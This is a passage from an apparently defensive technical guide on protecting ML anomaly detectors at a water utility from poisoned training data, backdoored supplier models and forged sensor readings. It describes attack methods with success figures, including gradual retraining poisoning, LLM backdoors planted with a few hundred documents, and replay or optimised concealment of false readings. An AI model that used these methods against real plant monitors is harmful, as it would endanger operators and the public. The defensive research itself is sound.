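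Ozbek and colleagues attribute the results to this difference between local and aggregate methods, though they did not test the explanation separately. Their set-up does rule out sampling as the cause. To save computing time, they trained LOF, KNN and ABOD on samples of 50,000 records, but they did the same for the SVM, which barely changed.

Some nearest-neighbour detectors are less fragile. *COMET* (2026) describes one that averages the distances to several stored patterns, and sparse, varied contamination had only a limited effect on its scores. Contamination is most dangerous when the contaminating records resemble both one another and the later attack, as records from successive seconds of the same attack usually do.

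### How much contamination is 1%?

SWaT records one reading a second. Most of the detectors drew their training data from a pool of about 276,700 normal records. One percent of that pool is about 2,770 records, or 46 minutes of attack data, which a single undetected attack could supply.

The utility records one reading a minute, which gives about 259,000 records in six months. In that dataset, 1% would be 43 hours of attack data, and the one-hour attack on the inlet would be only 0.02%. But five similar records are enough to mislead KNN, so the utility should count the records from each abnormal episode that remain in the training set, as well as calculating their percentage.

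The way the researchers split the data probably exaggerated the damage. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, they assigned individual records to training, validation and test sets at random, so neighbouring seconds of one attack could land in different sets. At 1% contamination, the injected records covered about one in every 20 seconds of the attacks, so a test record often had a near-copy in the contaminated training data. The experiment is a fair test of whether a detector will recognise an attack that its training data already contains, but it is weak evidence about whether contamination from one attack would hide a different one.

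The LSTM autoencoder's normal operating data stayed in time order, but its injected records came from the same random pool and could have included records from the later period used for testing. They also came from scattered moments, whereas a real attack would leave a continuous run of records.

Other choices in the experiment probably made the results milder than a plant should expect. Few owners have a labelled set of attacks for choosing the threshold, and an owner who instead sets it at the highest error seen in training may let one bad record raise it. The attacks were simple selections of existing records, and an attacker who optimised the contamination against a particular model might need less of it. All the data came from SWaT, and the researchers left most of the older methods at or near their default settings, so the ranking of methods may differ at another plant.

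### Wrong labels in supervised detectors

Some plants train a detector on labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. An attacker can then change the labels without altering the readings. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (2025), Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues tested this on 120,000 records from a simulated water chlorination process, half of them attacks. They reversed between 0% and 70% of the training labels, in steps of ten percentage points, and retrained a logistic regression model and an SVM.

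Randomly reversing labels did little damage until more than half of them were reversed. At 30%, for example, most of the records in any group still have the right label, so the model can learn the right rule. Targeted reversals, which changed the labels that the models were surest about, did damage well below that level. They also increased missed attacks, the more dangerous error, faster than false alarms, whereas random reversals increased false alarms faster.

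The paper's counts of missed attacks are less reliable than this pattern. For logistic regression, the count rises from 12 to 9,683 after targeted flips and to 11,993 after random ones, but the paper gives no flip rate for either. The test set contains 12,007 attack records and 11,993 normal ones, so the 11,993 may be a count of misclassified normal records rather than missed attacks.

These targeted errors were in the clearest cases, but reviewers naturally check borderline ones. The owner should therefore also have a second person examine every record whose label contradicts a confident prediction, ideally from a model trained on different data.

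### Building a training set that can be checked

The main official advice on protecting training data is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages owners of critical infrastructure to review the guide. The advice covers AI of every kind, so a plant has to work out how to apply it to historian exports and shift logs.

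To track where its training data came from, the utility should record the signals, dates and time zone of each export, the person who made it, and every later change, such as a deleted hour or a unit conversion. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only record of changes, so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. Each edit adds a new entry and leaves the original in place. But this history starts only when the system first stores the data, so it won't show that an attacker forged a level reading at the sensor.

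**Hashing and signing each export** makes later changes to the data detectable. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one level reading from 2.40 to 2.41 produces a different hash. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved that version, and anyone who later corrects the data signs the correction. The NSA advises checking the database's certificate at every training run and, if the check fails, aborting the run and auditing the database.

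Hashes and signatures reveal only changes made after signing, so the utility should sign each day's records the next morning, which leaves an intruder about a day to alter them before they are signed. If it instead waited six months and signed one large export, the signature would also cover anything an intruder had rewritten in the meantime. The signing key and a copy of the hashes should be on a machine that the historian server cannot reach, because an intruder who controls both the server and the key can sign false data.

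The utility should **compare the export with independent records**, such as shift logs, maintenance orders, the float switches' alarm history and, if it has one, a second level sensor. It should first align the clocks using an event that appears in several records, such as a planned pump stop. It can then run its two physical rules over the whole archive to find periods when the level does not match the pressure or the flows.

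This comparison would catch the forged tank level but could miss the hour with the inlet open, when all the readings were true and consistent. Catching that hour requires someone to notice that no work order explains a level of 3.60 metres. An attack that kept every reading within its usual range and left no trace in the logs would go undetected by either check. Logs on the same network as the historian are also weak evidence, since one intruder could alter both.

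**The utility could keep a trusted set of records out of training.** It would choose several weeks when staff read the tank's gauge by hand on every shift, and it would compare those readings with the historian's records. It would use some of these records to set the threshold and the rest for the final test. The agencies want training, development and evaluation data without overlap. In a plant, that means splitting the data by date and leaving a gap between the sets, because consecutive records are nearly identical.

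A trusted set is expensive and therefore small. Data from three weeks in March will not include the demand of a hot August, so a threshold that suits March may cause false alarms in summer. The set also needs some attacks, because without them the utility can measure only false alarms. The utility could simulate the attacks, or it could open the inlet for 20 minutes with an operator standing at the valve, which would raise the level by 0.4 metres.

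**Screening the remaining records.** The agencies recommend filtering out suspicious data before every training run, but many filters must be given the share of bad data in advance. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need this figure. It trains an autoencoder briefly and tracks how the reconstruction of each record changes in the first rounds. Normal records tend to follow similar paths, while anomalies end up in sparsely populated regions, and the method deletes the records in those regions. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, this cleaning improved F1 scores by 11.2% on average.

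The method treats every anomaly in the training data as harmful, which is a poor assumption for a plant. A start-up, a filter wash or an emergency test may be normal even if it takes up only a few hours a year. If the method deletes these records, the detector will raise an alert the next time an operator does the same thing. The method may also keep the records of a long attack, since hours of nearly identical records do not look sparse. Engineers should therefore group the flagged records into episodes and decide on each episode, keeping those that a work order explains. *CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technique for industrial data that reduces the influence of suspect records during training instead of deleting them. This may preserve rare normal states better, but it may also let the detector learn from some of the attack records.

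### Choosing a detector by its worst score

None of these checks guarantees clean data, so the utility also needs to know how its candidate detectors would perform if attack records got past them. It can add attack records to copies of the training set, retrain each candidate on each copy, and test every retrained detector on the trusted set. Across the copies, the additions should include both continuous episodes and scattered records, in amounts as small as a single episode.

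On clean SWaT scores alone, an owner would choose the LSTM autoencoder, with an F1 of 0.881, but its worst score after training on contaminated data was about 0.44. PCA scored 0.813 after clean training and never fell below about 0.77, which gives it the highest average of clean and worst scores among the 11 detectors. It also trained in 1.5 seconds, against 140 for the LSTM autoencoder. However, after clean training, PCA missed 31% of attack records, while the LSTM autoencoder missed 20% of attack windows. Whether PCA's miss rate is acceptable depends on how much the owner trusts the training data.

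Testing a detector against one kind of contamination is not enough. Ozbek and colleagues chose the settings of their two neural detectors partly by how well they scored under 10% similarity-targeted injection, but 1% random injection still halved the LSTM autoencoder's F1 score. A contamination test covers only the contamination that the testers thought of, which is the main reason to keep the earlier checks even when a detector does well.

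The agencies also suggest combining several different models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. This works only if the models fail in different ways. A majority vote between LOF, KNN and ABOD would probably have failed on SWaT, because the same 1% of records caused errors in all three. Pairing PCA with an autoencoder is more promising. The utility could investigate whenever either raises an alert, though this would produce more false alarms.

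Whichever candidate it prefers, the utility still has to test it against the 20- and 100-minute limits, which F1 does not measure.

### Models that someone else trained

A buyer usually cannot inspect the data behind a supplier's model, and ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that a large training set gives a large language model only weak protection, even though a few malicious documents are a tiny part of the total. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

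The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

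These results cast doubt on the agencies' suggestion to add clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues found that mixing in more clean data made little difference, although continued training on clean data alone slowly weakened a backdoor. Extra normal records would not protect KNN either, because the five attack records would still be the nearest. Dilution is more likely to work for a method like PCA, which depends on proportions.

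An engineer would notice gibberish and stop using an assistant that produced it. The experiments did not establish how many documents would make a model give plausible but wrong advice about a valve, or whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors survived such training, on clean data, in tool-using models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but small models are the ones a plant is most likely to run on its own servers.

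Backdoors also work in models that forecast sensor readings. In *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) built 45 backdoored versions of a spacecraft telemetry forecaster by poisoning one-thirtieth of the original data. Without its trigger, each version behaved almost exactly like the clean model, so accuracy tests would not expose it. In a competition linked to the European Space Agency, more than 200 teams tried to reconstruct the triggers. The teams had the clean model for comparison and knew the triggers' length, but an owner checking a supplier's update may not have these advantages. In power distribution, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Intention* that backdoored forecasts could disrupt grid operations, and that the size of the forecast error was a poor guide to the damage.

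Existing defences offer limited help. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, adapted 13 of them to forecasting models:

- Filters that accept or reject whole training samples achieved little. A backdoor may involve only a few signals, and the many clean ones hide it.
- Detecting triggers while the model runs was barely better than guessing. The best method scored 0.551 on a scale where chance is 0.5, and the checks made forecasts 4 to 100 times slower.
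- Further training on data known to be clean helped partly, which is another use for the trusted set.

Their own defence, TimeGuard, checks each signal separately during training and needs no trusted data. On road traffic data, it greatly weakened all three attacks they tried and raised the ordinary forecast error by less than 5%. On electricity transformer data, the closest they tested to data from a plant, it did little better against the strongest attack than the best existing defence, and it raised ordinary error by about 14%. Only whoever trains the model can use TimeGuard, so a buyer would have to ask the supplier to do so.

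The agencies advise buyers to obtain a formal certification that a model's training data contained no known compromised material. A supplier can honestly certify this even if it missed a backdoor, so the buyer should also ask how the supplier checked. A hash of the model, obtained through a separate channel, shows whether anyone changed the file during delivery, but not whether the supplier's original was already compromised.

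With a detector this small, the utility can more simply buy the software untrained and train it on its own signed records. It then doesn't have to trust the supplier's data, although the supplier's training code could still insert a backdoor. To check that code, an engineer can train a separate PCA detector with widely used open-source software and investigate any period in which the two detectors disagree.

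## Retraining a model that is in use

Drift gradually makes a detector less accurate, however clean its first training set was. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite a test on two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. Drift made a detector trained on the older data useless, and retraining on newer data solved the problem. But retraining also lets anyone who can falsify sensor readings influence what the next version learns as normal.

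In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners tell owners to "continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data" to reduce missed attacks and false alarms. In the same paragraph, they tell owners to validate models in simulation before deployment, but they don't mention that attackers can use updates to poison a model, or explain how to check the new data. NSA and its partners suggest, as a rule of thumb, that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may be right for most attackers, but a patient one can change the model slowly enough for the attack to look like drift.

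An owner who follows the advice to update continually therefore needs at least two safeguards. The owner has to compare each new version with a fixed standard, because comparing it with the previous version will not reveal a slow change. The owner also has to be able to restore an earlier version.

### How gradual poisoning works

Suppose an attacker who wants to overflow the tank has replaced the utility's level sensor and can make it report any level to both the PLC and the detector. The PLC holds the reported level at 2.40 metres, so a sensor that reads 1.60 metres too low would make it fill the tank to the full 4 metres. If the attacker introduced this error all at once, the reported level would contradict the pressure reading and the detector would raise an alert.

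Suppose also that the detector tolerates a reported level up to 6 centimetres below what the pressure implies. In the first month, the attacker makes the sensor read 5 centimetres low for a few hours on several days. The detector raises no alert, so the utility adds these records to the next training set. The next version learns from both true and false levels and tolerates an error of 11 centimetres. In the second month, the attacker makes the sensor read 10 centimetres low. If every retraining adds 5 centimetres, the detector will tolerate an error of 1.61 metres after 31 retrainings. That would take a month if the utility retrained daily, but more than two and a half years if it retrained monthly. The float switch at 3.8 metres would still sound its alarm, because it doesn't learn from data.

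Each false reading has to pass the current detector and shift the retrained version slightly in the direction the attacker wants. The retrained version must still accept accurate readings. Otherwise, it would raise alerts whenever the attacker let the sensor report the true level, and someone would investigate.

Kravchik and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, which in simplified notation is:

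choose P to minimise L(A, w\*)

where w\* is the w that minimises the training error on T and P together

subject to g(P) ≤ τ and g(V) ≤ τ

- P is the set of false readings that the attacker adds.
- A is the attack that the attacker wants to hide, such as a level reading 1.60 metres too low.
- T is the rest of the training data, and w\* is the set of model parameters that results from retraining on T and P.
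- L(A, w\*) is the retrained detector's error when it reconstructs the attack. The lower it is, the less visible the attack.
- τ is the alert threshold, and g is the score that the detector compares with it. At each time step, this detector takes the error of whichever signal it reconstructs worst, and g is the smallest of those errors in the alert window, all of which must exceed τ for an alert.
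- V is a set of honest records from normal operation.

The first constraint keeps the false readings from raising alerts, and the second prevents false alarms on genuine data. The problem is hard because the attacker chooses P but not w\*, and so must retrain a copy of the detector to evaluate each candidate set of false readings. The researchers tried two methods. Interpolation moves the readings in steps from normal values towards the attack. The gradient method works backwards through training to estimate how changing the readings would alter the retrained model.

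### Seven attacks on SWaT

The attacker in the 2021 experiments can falsify sensor readings but cannot enter the protected network between the PLC and SCADA, so the PLC and the detector always receive the same values. This is the attacker at the level sensor in the utility's threat model. The experiments assume a white-box attacker who also knows the retraining schedule. The plant retrains only on data that raised no alert, which blocks sudden poisoning.

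The researchers chose seven SWaT attacks, each of which falsifies a tank's level reading to make the tank overflow or run low. They had no record of the true levels during these attacks, so they simulated the attacks by making the same changes to readings from normal operation. The detector was an autoencoder that monitored three or four related signals, and the attacker could falsify only one of them. The table gives the average number of poisoning samples that interpolation needed. A sample is a stretch of readings that covers at least one full cycle of the process. Sequence length is the number of consecutive records that the autoencoder reconstructs together.

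| SWaT attack | False level reading | Threshold | Length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises 1 mm a second | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | Jumps to a dangerously high level | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 16 | Falls 1 mm a second | 0.1 | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 31 | Drops below the low setpoint | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| 32 | Jumps to a dangerously high level | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
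| 33 | Jumps above the high setpoint | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| 36 | Drops to a dangerously low level | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the gradient method in 20. The gradient method failed on attack 31 at every length, on attack 16 at lengths of 10 or more, and on attack 33 at length 30. It never succeeded where interpolation failed, but it sometimes needed fewer samples. For attack 36, it needed 8 samples at length 20, compared with 35 for interpolation, and 9 at length 30, compared with 32.

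The team retrained the detector after each sample, so the counts are roughly the number of retrainings the attacker would have to wait for. At a plant that retrains monthly, hiding attack 32 at length 30 would take about five months, and hiding attack 31 more than three years. The process would also drift for ordinary reasons during that time, which might undo some of the poisoning.

The threshold mattered as much as the length. At a threshold of 0.2, a fifth of a signal's normal range, the attacker could hide the two slow attacks, 3 and 16, with one or two samples at any length, because those attacks caused only a small error to begin with. At 0.1, attack 16 became the hardest of the seven to hide.

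*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, added two more water datasets. On BATADAL, interpolation hid a falsely low tank level at all four lengths with one to eight samples, while the gradient method failed at length 30. On WADI, interpolation failed at length 30 and needed at most three samples at the other lengths, while the gradient method succeeded at every length with 18 to 135 samples. So the failure of one method at a given length doesn't show that the detector is safe.

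### Why an earlier paper found the detector resilient

A year before the first of these papers, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested the same two methods on ten SWaT attacks, including the seven above, and could not hide any of them at full strength. When they weakened the attacks, they had partial success with four. Adding two more signals to the detector prevented three of these. The fourth, attack 31, was already below the detection threshold once weakened, even without poisoning, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 made it impossible to hide.

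Neither later paper cites the preprint or explains the difference, but comparing the set-ups rules out some explanations. For attacks 33 and 36, the preprint's larger detector monitored the same four signals as the 2021 detector, with the same sequence length of 2 and threshold of 0.2. Yet the attacker could not hide even a much weakened version of either attack in 2020, while one or two samples were enough in 2021.

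The most important change was probably in the attacks. The preprint used SWaT's recordings, in which many of the false values were far outside the normal range. In attack 32, for example, the level reading reached 1.81 on a scale where training data ran from 0 to 1. The 2021 paper instead altered normal readings by at most the width of the normal range. The other signals presumably kept their normal values, whereas the recordings include the plant's response to the false level. The team also scaled the data differently and trained the detector for longer, and no experiment separates the effects of these changes.

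Together, the papers suggest that an autoencoder is hard to poison into accepting extreme readings but much easier to poison into accepting moderate ones. This gives limited protection, because attackers can choose moderate values. In the utility's tank, a level reading could be wrong by 1.60 metres and still be within the normal range.

### When the process reacts

In a plant, controllers respond to a false sensor reading, and their response changes other signals that the detector monitors. These changes don't occur when a false reading is inserted into recorded data. To study these changes, Kravchik and colleagues used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 variables that its controllers can adjust. They designed four attacks, each of which falsified one flow sensor for two to three hours and caused a safety shutdown.

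Poisoning was much harder here. The controllers compensated for small false changes, while large ones shut the plant down at once. Poisoning also made the plant more fragile, so the attacker risked a shutdown before the attack began. The researchers had to build one model to predict how the other signals would respond and a second to predict shutdowns. They trained the second on 518 to 19,537 simulated cases per attack. They found the gradient method too erratic to use.

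With this preparation, interpolation succeeded in all four cases, using 4 to 11 samples. Before poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts during each attack. After poisoning, it raised none during three of the attacks. In the fourth, it raised 71, but only after the attacker had stopped falsifying readings and just before the shutdown, which was too late to be useful.

The attacker in this experiment had to know a lot about the plant, which is the most encouraging result for defenders. Few attackers will have an accurate simulator of the target plant, and rehearsing the attack on the plant itself could shut it down. But a water tank with one inlet is far simpler than a chemical plant, and an attacker could simulate it in a spreadsheet.

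### What the attacker must know, and what makes poisoning harder

The 2022 paper also tests attackers who know less about the detector, using artificial wave-like signals. In one test, the defender trained the detector with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters. The paper reports that poisoning carried over to two alternative optimisers in 40% and 28% of the cases where it had originally worked. These figures appear too low, because the text divides 13 and 9 successful transfers by 32 original successes, while the paper's table shows only 16. Dividing by 16 would give rates of 81% and 56%.

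Poisoning designed for a short sequence length usually worked on detectors with longer ones, but rarely the reverse. In these tests, the researchers added all the poisoning samples at once without first checking whether they would raise alerts, so the results may overstate the attack's success. When the defender used a convolutional network instead of an autoencoder, all 70 attempts failed. The poisoning still reduced the convolutional network's error by about as much as the autoencoder's, but not by enough to hide the attack. Keeping the optimiser secret is weak protection. A second detector of a different design is better, as long as the attacker doesn't know about it and poison both.

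The team tested three defences:

- **A lower threshold.** On SWaT, the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, and hiding attack 7 became impossible once the threshold was low enough. In a plant that drifts, a tight threshold will cause more false alarms, which creates pressure to retrain more often.
- **Longer sequences.** These usually required more poisoning samples and cost little accuracy. The average F1 score on SWaT was 0.846 for single records and between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40. The utility's autoencoder reads one record at a time, so this is worth trying. Its alerts need not come later, because the alert window can remain at three readings.
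- **Two detectors with different sequence lengths.** On artificial signals, hiding an attack of a given size took 8 samples against a detector of length 2, 5 against one of length 22, and 62 against both together.

These defences mostly slow the attacker down. In tests on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any attack. The rest failed because the detector's output layer could not produce values beyond a fixed range. An owner can ask whether a supplier's detector has such a limit.

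In newer research, Ozbek and colleagues point out that many plants rebuild their models periodically from historian logs rather than using detectors that adapt as they run. The Kravchik experiments do not fully represent this practice. The utility retrains this way every month. Its attacker could falsify the sensor gradually or insert records directly into the historian, bypassing the live detector. Ozbek's team also cites older work in which poisoning distorted PCA detectors by shifting what they had learned as normal. PCA held up well when the team contaminated its first training set, but that does not guarantee it would withstand an attacker who targets it over many retrainings.

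Screening the new data with a statistical test has a similar weakness, because data altered by an attacker can still pass. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes an attacker who alters, step by step, the data that engineers use to design a controller. The changes make the controller perform worse while evading a common test based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record is from the average, allowing for the normal spread of the signals and the correlations between them.

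Attackers can also target drift detectors. In malware detection, some defenders use them to pick out unfamiliar files, which analysts then label and add to the training set. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attackers who exploit this by submitting harmless files that contain a hidden trigger. The poison enters the training set even though the analysts label every file correctly. The plant equivalent would be an engineer who correctly confirms that a tank was operating normally but doesn't notice that its sensor was reading 5 centimetres low. In some cases, an attack that worked on the malware classifier worked less well on the drift detector, which is another argument for using models of different designs.

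### A retraining procedure for the utility

The utility should replace its monthly retraining with a monthly review. It should retrain only when there is a reason to, and deploy a new version only after it passes each of these gates.

1. **A written reason.** Good reasons include a new pump, a seasonal change in demand, or a rise in false alarms that an engineer has traced to a cause. If the level sensor disagrees with the hand-read gauge, the remedy is to repair the sensor, not to teach the detector to accept the error. This gate catches sensor faults and crude tampering, and it gives a patient attacker fewer retrainings to exploit. But an attacker can manufacture a reason, for example by causing false alarms until the staff ask for a new version.

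2. **A quarantine of 60 days.** New records wait this long before anyone can use them for training, which gives the staff time to learn of an intrusion, a faulty sensor or a wrong log entry. The quarantine also slows gradual poisoning. Each step now takes at least two months, so the 31-step attack on the tank would take more than five years, though a five-step attack would take only ten months. Waiting does not reveal an attack that nobody notices. It also leaves the detector out of date for two months after a genuine change, so an engineer may need to release some records early, after checking them against hand measurements.

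3. **A frozen reference model.** The utility keeps the first version of the detector, which it trained on signed and checked data, and never retrains it. Before each retraining, it runs the quarantined records through both this version and the current one. In the tank example, the current version accepts a level that is 10 centimetres too low in the second month, but the reference still tolerates only 6, so it raises an alert. The rule that compares level with pressure works in the same way and doesn't need training at all.

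The reference misses anything already in the first training set, as well as errors too small for it to detect. It also misses an attack that falsifies every related sensor consistently, which Kravchik and colleagues warn is realistic because sensors in one place often share the same protection and supplier. Checking the hand-read gauge would catch this falsification. Genuine drift will eventually make the reference raise alerts constantly. The utility should then train a new one on freshly checked data, because promoting the latest working version would preserve any poisoning in it.

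4. **A replay of known attacks.** Every candidate version must detect a fixed set of recorded and simulated attacks within the 20- and 100-minute limits, and must not raise too many false alarms on the trusted normal records. The utility should also compare the scores with those of earlier versions. The forged tank level in the first example scored 0.016, against a threshold of 0.005. If the next versions score 0.012 and 0.008, each one passes, but the margin is disappearing. This gate works well against poisoning designed to hide an attack in the set, and may not notice poisoning designed to hide a different one. The set should therefore include moderate false readings as well as extreme ones, and it should be stored where an intruder on the plant network cannot read it.

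5. **A limit on cumulative change.** An engineer takes the trusted records, lowers the level reading step by step and notes the smallest error that each version detects. The utility might require every version to detect an error of 15 centimetres. In the tank example, the first retrained version tolerates 11 centimetres and passes, but the second tolerates 16 and fails. A limit on the change from one version to the next would never stop the attacker, because each step is only 5 centimetres. The figure should come from the physical process. A level reading that is 15 centimetres too low leaves the water at 2.55 metres, well below the rim. Attacks that stay within the limit will pass, and so will changes in signals that the engineer doesn't test. Any increase in the alert threshold should count towards the limit, since it can hide an attack even if the model itself hasn't changed.

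6. **An engineer's approval.** Someone who knows the tank and did not prepare the data reviews the results of the earlier gates, then signs the new version. The utility can handle this as it would any other change to the plant's equipment. An engineer may notice that no maintenance record explains a shift in the data, which an automatic check could easily miss. The signature also prevents an intruder in the retraining pipeline from releasing a model unseen, provided that the signing key is elsewhere. But people approve what looks familiar, and a slowly poisoned sensor looks like a worn one. The form should therefore ask for the latest hand-read level and the difference from the sensor's reading.

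7. **A stored earlier version.** The utility keeps every version with its threshold, software and training records, with a copy off the plant network, and practises restoring one. CISA and its partners similarly advise owners to maintain a known good state and to decide in advance when to restore from a backup. Storage doesn't detect poisoning, but it limits how long a poisoned model stays in use. The most recent version may be poisoned too, so the utility should go back to the last one trained before the first suspect record. That version will probably raise more false alarms, because the plant has changed since then. If there are too many for the operators to handle, the utility should switch the detector off and rely on the physical rules and float switches until it has trained a replacement.

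## Testing attack detectors against manipulated sensor readings

Clean training data and careful retraining protect what a detector learns, but an attacker can still try to mislead the trained detector with false readings. Ordinary test scores don't reliably predict whether that would work. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on data from SWaT and BATADAL. One, a convolutional neural network, classified 99.7% of the original SWaT records correctly. After the researchers shifted the sensor readings by about 1% of each sensor's range, it got every record wrong.

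The utility can test its tank detector in a similar way before deployment, in five steps.

### 1. Choose the attacker's access

The tester first chooses between two attacker positions from the threat model, the level sensor and the link between the PLC and SCADA. Only an attacker on the link can send the detector one value while the PLC works with another. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) makes the same distinction.

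An attacker on the link to the detector has an easier task than one at the sensor. To hide a shut inlet, the attacker on the link can send the detector yesterday's readings, which never reach the PLC. The attacker at the sensor has to send a false level that makes the PLC move the valve and also looks normal to the detector. Yesterday's level would look normal, but it would give this attacker little control over the valve. In *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) assumed an attacker at the sensor.

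The two cases also need different tests. The utility's detector controls nothing, so the tank doesn't react to readings forged on the SCADA link, and the utility can test the detector by altering recorded data. For a level forged at the sensor, the utility needs to simulate the tank and its control logic, because the PLC responds to the forged level and recorded data doesn't include that response.

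The utility must also decide how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024), in *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, reviewed nine published evasion methods and found serious practical obstacles in five. Two of the five need recordings of the plant made during an attack to train the attacker's own model, and collecting those would probably set off the detector. The utility's threat model assumes that an attacker has several weeks of recordings of normal operation, and that an intruder at the supplier or in the retraining pipeline also has a copy of the detector. The utility should test the detector against both kinds of attacker.

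### 2. Fix which signals may change

Erba and colleagues built limits on the attacker's reach into the concealment attacks they presented in 2020. Their target was an autoencoder detector, and they compared three ways of forging readings:

- Replay sends readings that the attacker recorded at the same hour on an earlier day.
- The iterative attack uses full knowledge of the detector to find the readings with the largest reconstruction errors and replace them with more ordinary values.
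- The learning-based attack needs only recordings of normal operation. The attacker trains a separate autoencoder on them and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal.

The table gives the detector's recall, counted over the time steps of each attack.

| Data | Sensors the attacker can alter | No concealment | Replay | Iterative | Learning-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
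| BATADAL | Those of one PLC | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI | All | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | Those of one PLC | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

An attacker who can alter every sensor reading needs no skill, because replaying recorded readings works at least as well as the other attacks. If the attacker can alter only the readings from one PLC, the result depends on the plant. On WADI, replay barely worked, while the iterative attack was almost as effective as before. On BATADAL, replaying one PLC's sensors lowered the detector's recall, although replaying other partial sets of sensors had raised it. The tester should therefore use the wiring diagram to decide which sensors to manipulate together, rather than choose them at random.

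Keeping the detector's design secret gave little protection. The learning-based attack also worked against two other kinds of neural network, and 16 hours of WADI recordings were enough to cut recall to 0.24 when the attacker could alter every sensor. The researchers then ran the detector live on the WADI installation and repeated five physical attacks. It caught four when the attacks were not concealed, but none when they were concealed with either the iterative or the learning-based method. Five attacks is a small sample, but the test shows that forging the readings in real time is feasible.

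In a small plant, an attacker can sometimes forge every signal the detector uses. The utility has a single PLC, so an attacker who controls it can forge all four signals. The utility should run one set of tests with only the level falsified and another with all four signals falsified.

### 3. Limit the false readings to what the plant could produce

Ghosh and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. In simplified notation, it is:

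choose δ to minimise the size of δ

subject to:

- f(X + δ) is wrong
- every xₜ + δₜ is within the sensor's valid range
- ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ < 2τ

X is the series of true readings, xₜ is the set of readings at time t, δ is the change the attacker makes and f is the detector's verdict. The last line requires the change to be smooth, so that a false reading doesn't jump, and τ sets how smooth it must be. When a detector processes overlapping windows, a reading that falls in two windows must also have the same false value in both.

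The utility can write its limits as exact rules, because it knows the tank's depth, its fastest rates of filling and draining, and how level, pressure and flow relate. Ghosh and colleagues had no such model of their plants, so they approximated the physics with correlations between sensors, which are weaker than exact rules. For example, inflow raises a tank's level over the following hour, so the two may show hardly any correlation at a given moment.

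**Why image-style tests mislead.** Many evasion tests use methods developed for images, where the attacker has the whole image and can change any pixel slightly. Sensor readings arrive one at a time. If a detector judges the last 30 readings, it has already received 29 of them, and the attacker can alter only the newest. Erba, Murillo and colleagues describe a published attack that treats a block of readings as an image and changes any part of it. To do this live, an attacker would have to change readings the detector had already received or know future ones, so a test that allows it exaggerates the danger.

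The same tests can also miss the simplest attacks, because the tests allow only small changes. A forged tank level can be wrong by a metre as long as it looks ordinary. Erba and Tippenhauer tried three crude forgeries that need no knowledge of the physics or the detector. They replaced readings with the sensor's average value, with random noise around that average, or with a replay of earlier readings. The table shows recall for four published detectors when the attacker could alter every reading the detector used.

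| Detector | Data | Before | Constant | Noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares recent readings with a learned pattern | One SWaT tank level | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Learns rules that link sensors and actuators | BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Predicts the next reading | One BATADAL pressure | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| SVM that compares readings 100 time steps apart | Three simulated SWaT sensors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

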